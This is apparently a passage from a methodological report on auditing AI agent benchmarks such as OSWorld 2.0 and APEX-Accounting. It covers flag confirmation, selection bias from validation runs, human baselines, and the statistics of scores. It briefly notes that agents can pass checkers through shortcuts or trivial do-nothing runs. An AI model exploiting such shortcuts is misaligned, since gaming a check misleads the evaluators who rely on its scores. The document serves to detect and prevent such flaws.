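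There is less evidence on web and office benchmarks. Tu and colleagues leave web and desktop benchmarks to future work. Wang and colleagues audited 3,337 tasks from 23 benchmarks of agents and tool use and flagged major problems in 20.6% of the tasks, compared with 25.7% across all 168 benchmarks in their audit. Reviewers confirmed 73% of the 56 flags they checked. If that rate held for every flag, the true share across the 168 benchmarks would be closer to 19%, but the rate is uncertain (95% interval roughly 60% to 83%) and the checked flags came from only 12 benchmarks.

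Running a few pilot agents before the automated audit is worthwhile because their trajectories reveal faults that the files don't. When Auto Benchmark Audit ran without trajectories, it flagged as major only about half of the problems it flagged as major with them. The reviewers confirmed 23 of 25 major flags from the trajectory audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, though that is a different benchmark and a small sample.

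Benchmark authors should give the auditor successful runs as well as failed ones. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for faulty τ-bench airline tasks. Each model received the transcript of a failed run, the airline's policy and the reference answer. Each model's first instruction was to stop if the benchmark had not marked the run as a failure. This makes sense for finding wrongly rejected runs, and the audit of 150 failures in the previous section had the same limit. But an auditor restricted to failures would miss the do-nothing agent, because that agent's runs passed.

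### Why a flag is not yet a defect

A flag is a possible problem that a model has identified. *Veritas* gives the most detailed account of what happens to flags, and includes an audit of the checkers for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, another agent benchmark.

| Stage | Flags remaining |
|---|---|
| A model reported a suspected defect. | 723 |
| The code it cited exists. | 715 |
| Another model tried to refute the flag and could not. | 158 |
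| The team ran a test attempt against the real checker. | 70 |
| The test confirmed the defect. | 36 |

Only 5% of the original flags were confirmed as defects, but some of the others were probably real too, because the refuting model had to reject any flag that was in doubt. Of the 70 tests, 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the team's environment. The tests that gave a clear answer confirmed the flag in 36 of 38 cases.

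The share of tasks reported as faulty depends heavily on which stage of the audit is counted. Confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks (33%). Including tasks with flags that survived refutation but had no conclusive test raises the total to 62 (76%). A report that an audit "found problems" in some share of a benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether anyone tested those problems.

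Of the flags the refuting model rejected, 83% were rejected because the behaviour was intended or the flag exaggerated its importance, and only 4% because of misread code or invented numbers. Flags on intended behaviour are a particular problem in office benchmarks that contain deliberate contradictions. An auditor would have good reason to flag the two invoice totals in the earlier credit-note example, but a reviewer with the log of planned conflicts could reject the flag in a minute.

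Reviewers shouldn't reject a flag just because experts have already approved the task. In one of the biology tasks, the reference program silently drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five BenchGuard models flagged this, but the expert reviewers had not recorded it as a problem.

### Confirming flags and checking the rest

How to confirm a flag depends on which part of the task it concerns:

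| Part of the task | How a person can test the flag |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Give it to two people who haven't seen the checker, and compare what they produce. |
| Reference answer | Work out the answer again from the records without looking at the old one. |
| Checker | Prepare an attempt that the checker will score wrongly if the flag is right, and run it. |
| Environment | Reset the environment and try the blocked step from the agent's account. |

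Human reviewers still find many errors after automated checks. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how customer-service agents handle emotional customers, software replayed the reference trajectories, and a language model judged the cases where the replay was inconclusive. People then reviewed all 580 tasks and found that 101 (17%) needed correcting. As a further check, a person using the agent's tools completed selected tasks that every model had failed in every attempt.

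Reviewing every task is the safest choice, but at ten minutes each, 580 tasks would take about 97 hours. Authors who don't have that much time should review every serious flag and a random sample of the unflagged tasks. The sample has to be fairly large to be reassuring. If reviewers find no defects in 30 unflagged tasks, they can be 95% confident only that no more than about 10% of the unflagged tasks are defective. With 59 clean tasks, that limit falls just below 5%.

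Testing the auditor on cases with known answers also helps. The *Veritas* team ran its auditing model on two checkers, one they had written to be correct and one with a planted defect. The model reported nothing for the correct checker and found the defect in the other. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but benchmark authors could easily plant 20 defects in copies of their own tasks, such as a wrong date in a reference answer or a missing permission, and count how many the auditor finds.

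After each repair, authors should rerun the reference solver and the trivial agents, because a checker loosened to accept one more valid answer may now also accept an empty reply.

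## Keeping feasibility checks out of the reported results

Developers usually watch people, scripts and agents attempt a benchmark's tasks many times before releasing it. These attempts are *validation runs*, which test whether the benchmark works. A *reported run* tests how well an agent does, and its result counts towards a published score. The two can look identical in the logs. If an agent fails a task in a validation run, the developers look for a fault in the task and may change or remove it, whereas a failure in a reported run lowers the agent's score. If they use the same attempt for both purposes, they fit the benchmark to the agent they are measuring.

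In ERP-Bench, the reference solutions got full marks on all 300 tasks, as expected, because the solver that produced them had already worked out the answers. This 100% belongs in the description of the benchmark, as evidence that full marks are possible. If a results table listed it beside the agents' scores, readers could mistake it for the performance of a very good agent.

### What selection does to two equal models

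Suppose a benchmark has 100 feasible tasks, and models A and B attempt each task once. Each model solves 60 tasks, and both solve the same 40. That means A alone solves 20, B alone solves 20, and neither solves the remaining 20. The scores depend on which tasks the authors keep:

| Tasks the authors keep | Number of tasks | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 100 | 60% | 60% |
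| Only those A solved | 60 | 100% | 67% |
| Those A or B solved | 80 | 75% | 75% |
| Only those A failed | 40 | 0% | 50% |
| All except those both solved | 60 | 33% | 33% |

A's success on a task shows that the task is feasible, but keeping only the tasks that A solved removes the 20 equally feasible tasks that only B solved. This gives A a lead of 33 points over an equally good model. Dropping the tasks that A solved, perhaps to make the benchmark harder, favors B instead.

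Keeping every task that either model solved preserves the tie, but it raises both scores by 15 points because it removes only tasks that both models failed. It is also unfair to other models. If model C also solved 60 of the original tasks, including 15 that neither A nor B could solve, the filter would remove those 15. C would then score 45 out of 80, or 56%, and come last.

### When a second attempt can go differently

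These figures are based on the assumption that repeat attempts give the same result, so if A solves or fails a task once, it always will. In that case, it makes no difference whether the authors keep the attempts they used for selection or run the models again.

Real agents are less predictable. Assume now that A always solves 40 of the tasks, solves another 40 half of the time, and never solves the other 20. It still averages 60 out of 100. In the validation run, it solves the 40 reliable tasks and about 20 of the uncertain ones, and the authors keep those 60. In a fresh run, it solves the 40 reliable tasks again but only about 10 of the 20 uncertain ones, so it scores about 83%. If p is A's chance of solving a task, its expected score in the fresh run is:

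average of p² ÷ average of p = 0.50 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 83%

If the two models' attempts are independent and 40 is their average overlap, B still averages 67% when the models are run again, because the selection didn't depend on B's luck. The rerun therefore halves A's false lead, from 33 points to 17. If A had the same 60% chance on every task, it would average 60% on the rerun and have no false lead, since the selected tasks would be no easier for A than the others.

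Results on office tasks can vary a lot between attempts. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) ran nine models eight times each on 160 bookkeeping tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 20.1% of the tasks at least once but only 1.9% in all eight attempts. Results vary less on other benchmarks. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports that agents both succeeded and failed at the same task in about a third of agent-task pairs in one benchmark, compared with under 1.5% in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

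Authors who use a model's attempts to select tasks should not report those attempts as results. They need to run the model again, and even then they should explain how they chose the tasks.

### Dropping tasks because models solve them

Benchmark developers often remove easy tasks because a benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score above 95%. WebArena-Pro discarded drafts that an agent solved at its first attempt. For OccuBench, Hu and colleagues dropped tasks with a success rate of 0% or 100% in trial attempts, and kept the difficulty level with the lowest success rate for each remaining task. The lowest of several uncertain rates is likely to be low partly by chance, so later scores will tend to be somewhat higher than the trial scores.

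APEX-Accounting, a particularly well-documented case, began with 599 candidate tasks, each set in one of several simulated companies. Frontier models scored too well on these tasks to leave much room for comparison, so Benchek and colleagues tested three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 16 hardest tasks from each eligible company. The ten companies with the lowest scores became the benchmark, and the eleventh became a public practice set. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then placed fourth and eighth of nine on the leaderboard.

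Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the scores of the filtering models and others in their families. They don't think it explains the order of the leaderboard, because they averaged over three models and the successors of two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came first and third. But those ranks don't show that the effect was small, since a family can rank high even with lowered scores.

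The practice set gives a rough way to look for one, because it was the easiest of the 11 companies for the filtering models. On average, the four ranked models from the filtering families scored 10.2 points higher there than on the main benchmark, while the other five scored 3.1 points higher. Opus 4.8 gained 13.8 points, the most of any model, while Muse Spark 1.1 lost 0.2. Muse beats Opus on the main benchmark by 52.6% to 48.0%, but loses to it on the practice set by 52.4% to 61.8%. A filter biased against Opus would produce this pattern. However, the practice set has only ten tasks, all from one law firm, and Grok 4.5 gained 10.3 points even though it isn't related to any of the filtering models. This evidence makes the order of Muse and Opus doubtful, but isn't strong enough to reverse it.

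Researchers saw the same problem in older language tests. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering questions against a stronger model lowered the scores of all models tested. On two datasets, the scores ended up between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change a model's rank. The filtered questions could also be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the filtering model. Even when tasks are selected without regard to results, the selection can change which model ranks first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ranked 55 models on every possible choice of four tasks from a set of eight and found six different outcomes for first place.

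There is, however, a good argument for selecting tasks by past pass rate. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied eight benchmarks and found that testing new agents only on tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70% preserved their ranking well. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and gave more reliable rankings than a random sample of tasks. Predictions of the full benchmark score were much less reliable, especially for agents with new scaffolds.

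This differs from the APEX filter in two ways that probably matter. It uses pass rates from many earlier agents, so no single family's weaknesses determine which tasks remain, and it removes very hard tasks as well as easy ones. Authors who want a harder or cheaper benchmark should copy both features and report the result as a ranking, not as a success rate on the original range of work.

### Repairing a checker on one model's attempts

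Repairs to a benchmark can bias a comparison even if every repair is correct. Suppose agents A and B each complete 65 of 100 tasks, but the checker wrongly rejects five valid solutions from each, on different tasks. Both score 60%. If the benchmark's developers read only A's failed attempts and fix the five mistakes they find there, A scores 65% and B still scores 60%, although the agents are equally good.

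This problem is most likely when a model's developers make the corrections themselves. According to the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), Qwen-UI-Agent's published scores on the original WebArena, 73.6% and 69.2% for two sizes of model, include its developers' corrections to some reference answers and checkers. Others have found many faults in WebArena, so many of these corrections may be right. But the corrected scores can't be compared with a rival's score under the official checkers, and the developers had an obvious reason to examine their own model's failures more closely than its undeserved passes. Also publishing the scores under the official checkers would show how much the corrections contributed.

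Benchek and colleagues had stronger safeguards when they chose a language model to judge answers in APEX-Accounting. They tested ten candidates on 120 attempts by three ranked models. Three experts had independently labelled each of the 1,687 criteria in those attempts as met or unmet, so the sample could reveal whether a judge was too lenient or too strict. The chosen judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed with the experts on 97.1% of the criteria and was not on the leaderboard.

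The judge's errors still differed slightly across models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had a precision of 91.8% and a recall of 96.5%. Dividing recall by precision gives 1.05, so the judge marked about 5% more criteria as met than the experts did. For the other two models, the difference was under 2%. Benchek and colleagues conclude that no model's score was inflated, but 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's score is about 2.5 points, which is most of its 3.5-point lead over Opus 4.8. With only 40 attempts per model, this difference may be chance, so it is worth checking on a larger sample that includes the six ranked models left out of the test.

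### Frontier agents in OSWorld 2.0's quality checks

The final stage of quality assurance for *OSWorld 2.0* used attempts by "multiple frontier agents", which the description of the quality checks doesn't name. The published ranking covers seven models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Kimi 2.6, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus. Some of the agents probably used these models, because the seven include several of the strongest available at the time.

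The team used the attempts to correct tasks and scoring rules, and removed only tasks that stayed infeasible or ambiguous. This is much safer than removing tasks because a model passed or failed them. The team also looked for both undeserved passes and wrongly rejected solutions. The remaining risk, as in the example above, is that one model could get credit for unusual solutions because the team saw them, while another model's equally good solutions might still fail.

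The discussion of limitations mentions that scores may depend on the mix of tasks and on chance, but it doesn't mention this risk, which matters more when scores are close. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, a gap of about eight tasks that would take many one-sided repairs to produce. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 in their best settings is less than three tasks, so a few such repairs could account for it.

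The team separated official results from development runs by recording a verification status for each run, along with the version details described earlier. All the published experiments used a single fixed release. These measures keep old validation attempts out of the results, but they can't undo any influence those attempts had on the tasks.

Checks made before any agent runs avoid this influence. AutoBuddy-Bench's automatic acceptance check, described earlier, can't favour a model because no model has produced a result yet. But it can miss problems. Chen and colleagues had to leave up to seven tasks out of each run's scores, even though the simulated company had passed every check, because an agent's work on one task had already changed the records that another task started from.

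Cases like this support the main objection to a strict separation, that agents find faults people and scripts miss. Agents try routes that no author considered, and they use the same screens and tools as the agents on the leaderboard. Testing with only old, unranked models would also miss some faults, because a weak agent may never reach the last third of a long task. Authors can still learn from agent attempts without including those attempts in the reported results. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a pilot study exposed shortcuts in the original setup, and the researchers closed them in the protocol for the main experiments.

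Agent attempts also can't show that a benchmark is free of faults. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) identifies 24 tasks in a benchmark called AutoLab where an agent could score through a shortcut. Several agents completed such tasks without using the shortcut, but it remained available to others. Clean pilot attempts therefore don't remove the need to inspect the checker and environment directly.

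### Feasibility checks and human baselines

Human feasibility checks also need to be kept separate from reported results. A person checking feasibility may retry, ask about a confusing instruction and come back after the task's author has fixed a missing file. This is a good way to repair a task. However, a *human baseline* measures how often people succeed under the conditions the agents face, so the final success rate from these checks does not qualify as one.

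| | Feasibility check | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether someone can complete the task | How often a particular group completes it |
| Participants | People without the author's private knowledge | A described group who have not seen the tasks |
| Attempts | As many as they need | As many as each agent gets |
| Response to a faulty task | Repair it and try again | Repair it, then start again with new participants and new agent runs |
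| What to publish | A record for each task | A success rate, with the participants' experience and the limits on their attempts |

Retries alone can raise the success rate a lot. If people succeed 72% of the time and a second attempt is independent of the first, 92% will succeed within two attempts (1 − 0.28²). People learn from the first attempt but also repeat some mistakes, so the real gain could be larger or smaller.

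Xie and colleagues used both kinds of human attempt in the original OSWorld. For each task, two authors who had not written it tried to complete it, reported problems and helped revise it. In a separate test, computer science students with basic computer skills completed 72.36% of the tasks without having seen them or used the software before.

This figure is closer to a human baseline than to a feasibility check, but the students and agents worked under different conditions. The agents had to stop after 15 steps, while students spent 15 minutes or more on some tasks. Xie and colleagues also fixed faulty tasks they found during the human and agent experiments, so those attempts partly served as validation runs. A student's failure on a faulty task is weak evidence of how well people can do the repaired version.

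Two sound studies can report different human baselines for the same set of tasks because their participants and conditions differ. The students in Xie and colleagues' study completed about 88% of 100 tasks sampled from WebArena, whereas the computer science students in WebArena's own study completed 78.24%.

Later comparisons often omit these details. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) notes that agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026 and describes this as surpassing the human baseline. That baseline comes from students using unfamiliar software on the original version of the tasks. The comparison suggests that agents now do better than people new to the software on tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show how they would do against an office worker who uses the same spreadsheet program every day.

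### Rules for validation runs and exclusions

In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), an agent's developers state that their reported results come only from complete runs with a frozen configuration. They also published records of development runs and runs with older configurations, so readers can see which runs were excluded. They found and corrected one reporting error, a score of 77.6% on the GAIA benchmark that combined results selected in different ways. Readers must still trust the developers' assurance that no test item influenced a prompt or training set, but they can compare the reported scores with the full set of runs.

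Benchmark authors can adopt the same practice by labeling each attempt "validation" or "reported" before it starts and storing the two kinds separately. The label should never change after someone has seen the result. For each attempt, the validation log should record the model, the scaffold, and any change to the benchmark that followed.

Ideally, the ranking will exclude the models used for validation and any closely related models that may share their weaknesses. If only the newest models can reach the harder parts of a task, authors can use several from different developers and hide the models' names from the person who decides whether to repair or remove the task. They should then freeze the benchmark and run every model again.

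Authors also need to write down the acceptance rules before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose a threshold that makes the tasks look good. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that agents act on, set a minimum average expert rating of 4 in advance. In a sample of 120 tasks, 95.6% reached it.

The reason for an exclusion should concern the task or the conditions of the run, never whether a ranked model succeeded:

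| Situation | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| A required file is missing. | Repair or remove the task for every model. |
| The task tests something outside the benchmark's scope. | Remove it before anyone sees the scores. |
| Every model succeeds. | Keep the task, or move it to a separate set of easy tasks and publish both scores. |
| Every model fails. | Inspect the task, but keep it unless someone finds a fault. |
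| The provider's service fails during a run. | Repeat the run under the same limits, and report any result that is still missing. |

APEX-Accounting illustrates the second rule. Before filtering for difficulty, Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks where the model should refuse or ask for clarification, because the benchmark had no simulated user to answer. Removing these tasks narrows what the benchmark tests, but the choice of tasks didn't depend on which models did well.

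Benchmarks also need a rule for handling failed runs. Benchek and colleagues give a model zero if it runs out of steps or submits nothing, and exclude runs that an outside fault stopped. Chen and colleagues give zero if their own software fails while an agent is carrying out a task. Either rule can work if it applies to every model, but Chen and colleagues' rule lowers scores for faults the agent didn't cause. They also exclude tasks altered by earlier work, but only when the agent fails them. It would be fairer to exclude those tasks when the agent passes them too.

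Some tasks will remain in dispute, so authors should publish scores with and without them. Suppose reviewers disagree about eight tasks out of 100. Model A passes 60 tasks, including seven of the disputed ones, and model B passes 58, including two of them. A leads by 60% to 58% on the full set. Without the disputed tasks, A has 53 passes out of 92 and B has 56, so B leads by 61% to 58%. Publishing only one pair of scores would hide the fact that the ranking depends on the disputed tasks.

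## Running agents and interpreting their scores

Once a benchmark is frozen, researchers can start the runs whose scores they will report. Changing the setup can affect these scores more than switching to a better model.

OSWorld-Verified offers unusually good evidence of this because its maintainers list the step limit, number of runs and permitted tools beside each verified result. Most of the examples below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the list as of 7 August 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard that Snorkel AI hosts, and the figure on changed instructions comes from Epoch AI.

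### What to fix and publish

| Setting | How much it can matter |
|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning effort | Claude Opus 5 has two results at each effort level on OSWorld 2.0. It completed 18.8% and 22.3% of tasks at low effort, and 31.4% and 44.3% at maximum effort. |
| Scaffold | The model o3 scored 23.0% alone and 56.0% inside a scaffold called Agent S2.5, both with 100 steps. |
| Tools | Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% using only the screen and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, which can also run code. |
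| Step limit | Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. |
| Attempts per task | Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 62.6% with one attempt and 69.9% when it could choose the best of ten. |
| Environment version | After OSWorld's major update of July 2025, its maintainers changed about 10% of the instructions again. |
| Excluded tasks | Some developers report OSWorld 2.0 scores only for the tasks that work without internet access. |

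The comparison for Sonnet 4.6 changes the scaffold and the tools together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from running code. Measuring that would require changing one setting at a time.

A model's name may not fully identify the system that was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. R&D World (2026) explains that when a safety classifier interrupts the earlier Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 takes over mid-trajectory. A "Fable 5" score can therefore include some of Opus 4.8's work, and a good report would give how many attempts involved a switch.

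The amount an agent can do in one step also varies. With a limit of 150 steps on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 20.3%. With 500 steps, they were almost level, at 49.5% and 49.1%. But GPT-5.5 could send several actions in one step, while Opus 4.7 used the standard setting in those runs. Some of GPT-5.5's lead at 150 steps probably came from taking more actions per step. Publishing the number of actions and the elapsed time would make such comparisons fairer.

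### Current scores on OSWorld-Verified

Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a scaffold that can run code, has the highest verified score on Yutori's copy of the list, at 90.2%. Among models that use only the screen, Claude Fable 5 scores highest at 86.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 83.4% and Muse Spark 1.1 at 80.7%. The developers' own figures, which R&D World collected in June 2026, are similar: 85.0% for Fable 5, 83.4% for Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

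These agents may be close to the highest score the benchmark allows. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks had serious errors. If that were still true and every faulty task counted as a failure, no agent could score much above 90%. The actual limit is uncertain because some faulty checkers are too lax and the maintainers have kept fixing errors. Still, a gap of two or three points between agents at this level could easily come from the remaining faults.

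### Binary and partial scores on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has much more room for improvement, but people quote both its binary completion score, which requires every checkpoint to pass, and its partial score, which doesn't. An agent that fills in most fields of an expense claim correctly but never submits it can earn a good partial score, even though the employee won't be reimbursed.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks in June 2026. Of the later reported scores of 44%, 63% and 73%, only the 44% also measures binary completion, so the four figures can't be read together as rapid progress. The table draws on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Steel.dev's collection of published results, and OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*.

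| Agent and source of the result | Binary | Partial | Partial score on unfinished tasks | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | 500 steps, several actions per step |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | Not published | 62.6% | Unknown | One agent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% | 500 steps |
| Sai, Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | 62% | Simular's own scaffold |
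| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Not published | 72.6% | Unknown | August release, offline tasks only |
| Claude Opus 5, Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | 54% | 500 steps, maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5, second result on Snorkel's leaderboard | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% | Maximum effort |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% | August release, altered tasks and grading |

The fourth column follows from the other two scores. A finished task has a partial score of 100%, so if B is binary completion and P is the partial score, the average for unfinished tasks is:

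(P − B) ÷ (1 − B)

Opus 4.8 averaged (0.548 − 0.206) ÷ 0.794, or about 43%, on the tasks it left unfinished. Sai scored considerably higher on its unfinished tasks, which explains most of its lead in partial score over the June result. It completed only about eight more tasks per hundred.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, mistook one measure for the other. Cross presented Sai's 73% as a success rate and concluded that about three-quarters of the tasks could be done without human help, but Sai completed just over a quarter of them under binary scoring.

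The 44% is uncertain, partly because Snorkel's leaderboard lists two results for Opus 5 at maximum effort with the same tool setting, 44.33% and 31.43%, and doesn't explain the difference. They may come from different releases of the benchmark, since Steel.dev notes that the June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading. The 44.33% also may not cover all 108 tasks, since no whole number of tasks out of 108 gives that percentage, but 43 out of 97 does. If 11 tasks are missing, the score on the full set could be anywhere from 39.8% (if Opus 5 would have failed all 11) to 50.0% (if it would have completed them all).

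Opus 5's partial score varies just as widely with the setup. Snorkel AI's run gave 68.3%, and the benchmark team's run on the offline tasks gave 70.2%. Anthropic reported an average of 70.6% over five runs, but Tabbit reproduces a later Anthropic table that lists 75.4%. The second result on Snorkel's leaderboard is 77.7%. These scores span more than nine points, which is more than OpenAI's lead of about seven points with Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol.

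Anthropic's later table, released with Fable 5.1, gives that model a score of 77.9% on altered tasks and grading. It also gives the older Fable 5 a score of 72.9%, up from 66.1% in Anthropic's previous comparison. The alterations may well correct real faults, but they seem to raise scores by about five to seven points, so Fable 5.1's score can't be compared with a rival's score under the official rules.

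Epoch AI charts binary completion and keeps the partial score in its data. That seems the right priority for readers who want to know whether agents finish the work, but the partial score better shows progress on tasks that no agent completes. The two measures can also rank agents differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed ten tasks at medium effort and nine at maximum effort, but its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%.

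### Subgoals and wasted steps

Neither measure records how the agent reached the final state, but *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the process. It divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and an agent must finish each subgoal before starting the next. An agent that fails at the ninth subgoal therefore gets a different result from one that fails at the first, even if neither produces the final file.

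A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges the whole trajectory. It labels each step with the subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Wang and colleagues compared its labels with 67,264 human labels, which took more than 5,000 hours to produce. The model correctly judged whether a subgoal was completed for 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% for a second person working independently. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, so the published scores use human judgments of which subgoals were possible.

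GPT-5.6 Sol, as a contestant, completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals but finished every feasible subgoal in only 74.8% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed fewer subgoals, 86.7%, but finished all the feasible ones in 77.7% of tasks, the highest share of any contestant. Opus 4.8 failed fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol but missed about twice as many subgoals in the tasks it failed. A company whose staff can finish an almost complete job might reasonably prefer GPT-5.6 Sol.

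The order of the top four agents is less certain than their decimal scores make it look, because they are within two points of each other and one wrong verdict on a subgoal can change the result for a whole task. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged its own work. Wang and colleagues find it reassuring that it placed below four other models, but it might have placed even lower with a neutral judge.

Process scoring counts a subgoal as complete if any step completes it, so an agent that enters the right total and later overwrites it would keep the credit. A check of the final state would catch this, which is a good reason to use both methods.

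The labels are most useful for finding out what to fix. Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on each impossible subgoal it attempted, while Claude Opus 5 spent 9.5. Opus 5 had different lapses, such as spending 59 steps on irrelevant actions in one successful attempt before returning to the task.

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) recorded how people do all 369 original OSWorld tasks to measure how many unnecessary steps agents take. The leading agents of the time took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The best of the 16 agents compared succeeded on 42.5% of tasks but scored only 17.4% on the strictest efficiency measure.

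An agent's running time grows faster than its number of steps. On a sample of 37 tasks, Agent S2 spent 75% to 94% of its time planning and reviewing its own actions. It sent the model its whole history at every step, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Changing the line spacing of two paragraphs took an agent 12 minutes, while a person would need less than 30 seconds. Today's agents are faster, but two agents with equal success rates can still differ greatly in speed and price. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna finished 74.4% of tasks at $0.51 each, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished 74.8% at $9.56 each.

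### How uncertain a score is

Even a perfectly documented score has a margin of error, because the tasks are only a sample of the work they represent. If an agent attempts n tasks once each and succeeds in a share p of them, the standard error is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, the standard error is √(0.206 × 0.794 ÷ 108), or 3.9 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the score is 20.6% plus or minus about 8 points. This calculation assumes one attempt at each of the 108 tasks, which may not be quite right, because completing 22 of 108 tasks would give 20.4%. A few attempts may be missing, or the reported score may be an average of several runs.

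A single agent's margin of error is a poor guide to whether one agent is better than another, because both attempted the same tasks. The comparison depends on how many tasks only one of them completed. Opus 4.8 completed about 22 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 14. If they had 12 of these in common, Opus alone completed ten and GPT-5.5 alone completed two. Equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time by chance. If they had only four in common, the split would be 18 to ten, and the chance would be about 19%. Only the first split would be good evidence that Opus is better, even though the totals are the same in both cases.

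Readers can make this comparison only if the benchmark publishes a result for each task. *OSWorld 2.0* has 1,835 such results publicly available. They also show how much an agent's success depends on the task. A statistical model was fitted to 80% of the results, accounting for each agent's ability, each task's difficulty and the conditions of the run. When it was tested on pairs of one success and one failure from the remaining results, it rated the success as more likely about 94% of the time.

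Repeating the whole benchmark reduces only part of the uncertainty. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% over ten runs of OSWorld-Verified, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula above gives a standard error of 2.5 points for a single run on 369 tasks. Because variances add, random variation between runs accounts for 1.5² ÷ 2.5², or roughly a third, of the variance. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same in every run. Averaging ten runs therefore lowers the standard error only from 2.5 to about 2.1 points.

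Extra runs are much more useful for comparing two agents on the same fixed tasks, because the choice of tasks affects both agents. Adding tasks helps more than adding runs when the goal is to predict performance on other work. Most of the verified results come from a single run but are listed with a standard deviation of 0.0. That field should be blank, because the variation between runs can't be estimated from one run.

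Reported scores also depend on which runs developers choose to publish. According to Steel.dev, Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on OSWorld 2.0 is the best of three runs, while Anthropic's 70.6% for Opus 5 is an average of five. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

### Success in any attempt or in every attempt

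Repeated attempts can also answer two different questions. Pass^k, described earlier, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

An agent with six successes in eight attempts has a pass@2 of 1 − 1 ÷ 28, or 96%, and a pass^2 of 54%. Both figures describe the same eight attempts, so readers can't tell which metric a report means if it says only "two attempts".

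The gap between the measures depends on whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. Consider two invented agents that both average 80%:

| Agent | One attempt | Any of five attempts | All five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | Over 99.9% | 33% |

Real agents fall between the two. In the experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5 averaged 57.6% and completed 45.4% of tasks in all three attempts. If it had been equally likely to complete every task, it would have completed about 19% of them in all three attempts.

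Pass@k suits work such as drafting a chart, where failed attempts do no harm and someone can easily recognise a good result. Pass^k is the relevant measure for paying invoices.

An agent that chooses the best of its ten attempts has to pick one without seeing the checker's verdict, so its score can't exceed its pass@10. According to Cross, Agent S was the first system to beat the human baseline on OSWorld, with 72.6% against 72.36%. On the verified list, that 72.6% belongs to Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, choosing from ten attempts per task. The students who set the human baseline did not choose from ten attempts, and with Opus 4.5 and a single attempt, Agent S3 averaged 66.0%.

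### From true success to the observed score

Broken tasks and checker errors shift a score in ways that more runs can't fix. Their combined effect is easy to calculate. Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 tasks:

1. 5% of the tasks are broken. These 50 count as failures whatever the agent does, which leaves 950 sound tasks.
2. The agent really completes 80% of the sound tasks, or 760. The checker wrongly rejects 10% of these, so 684 pass.
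3. The agent fails the other 190 sound tasks. The checker wrongly accepts 2% of these, or about four.
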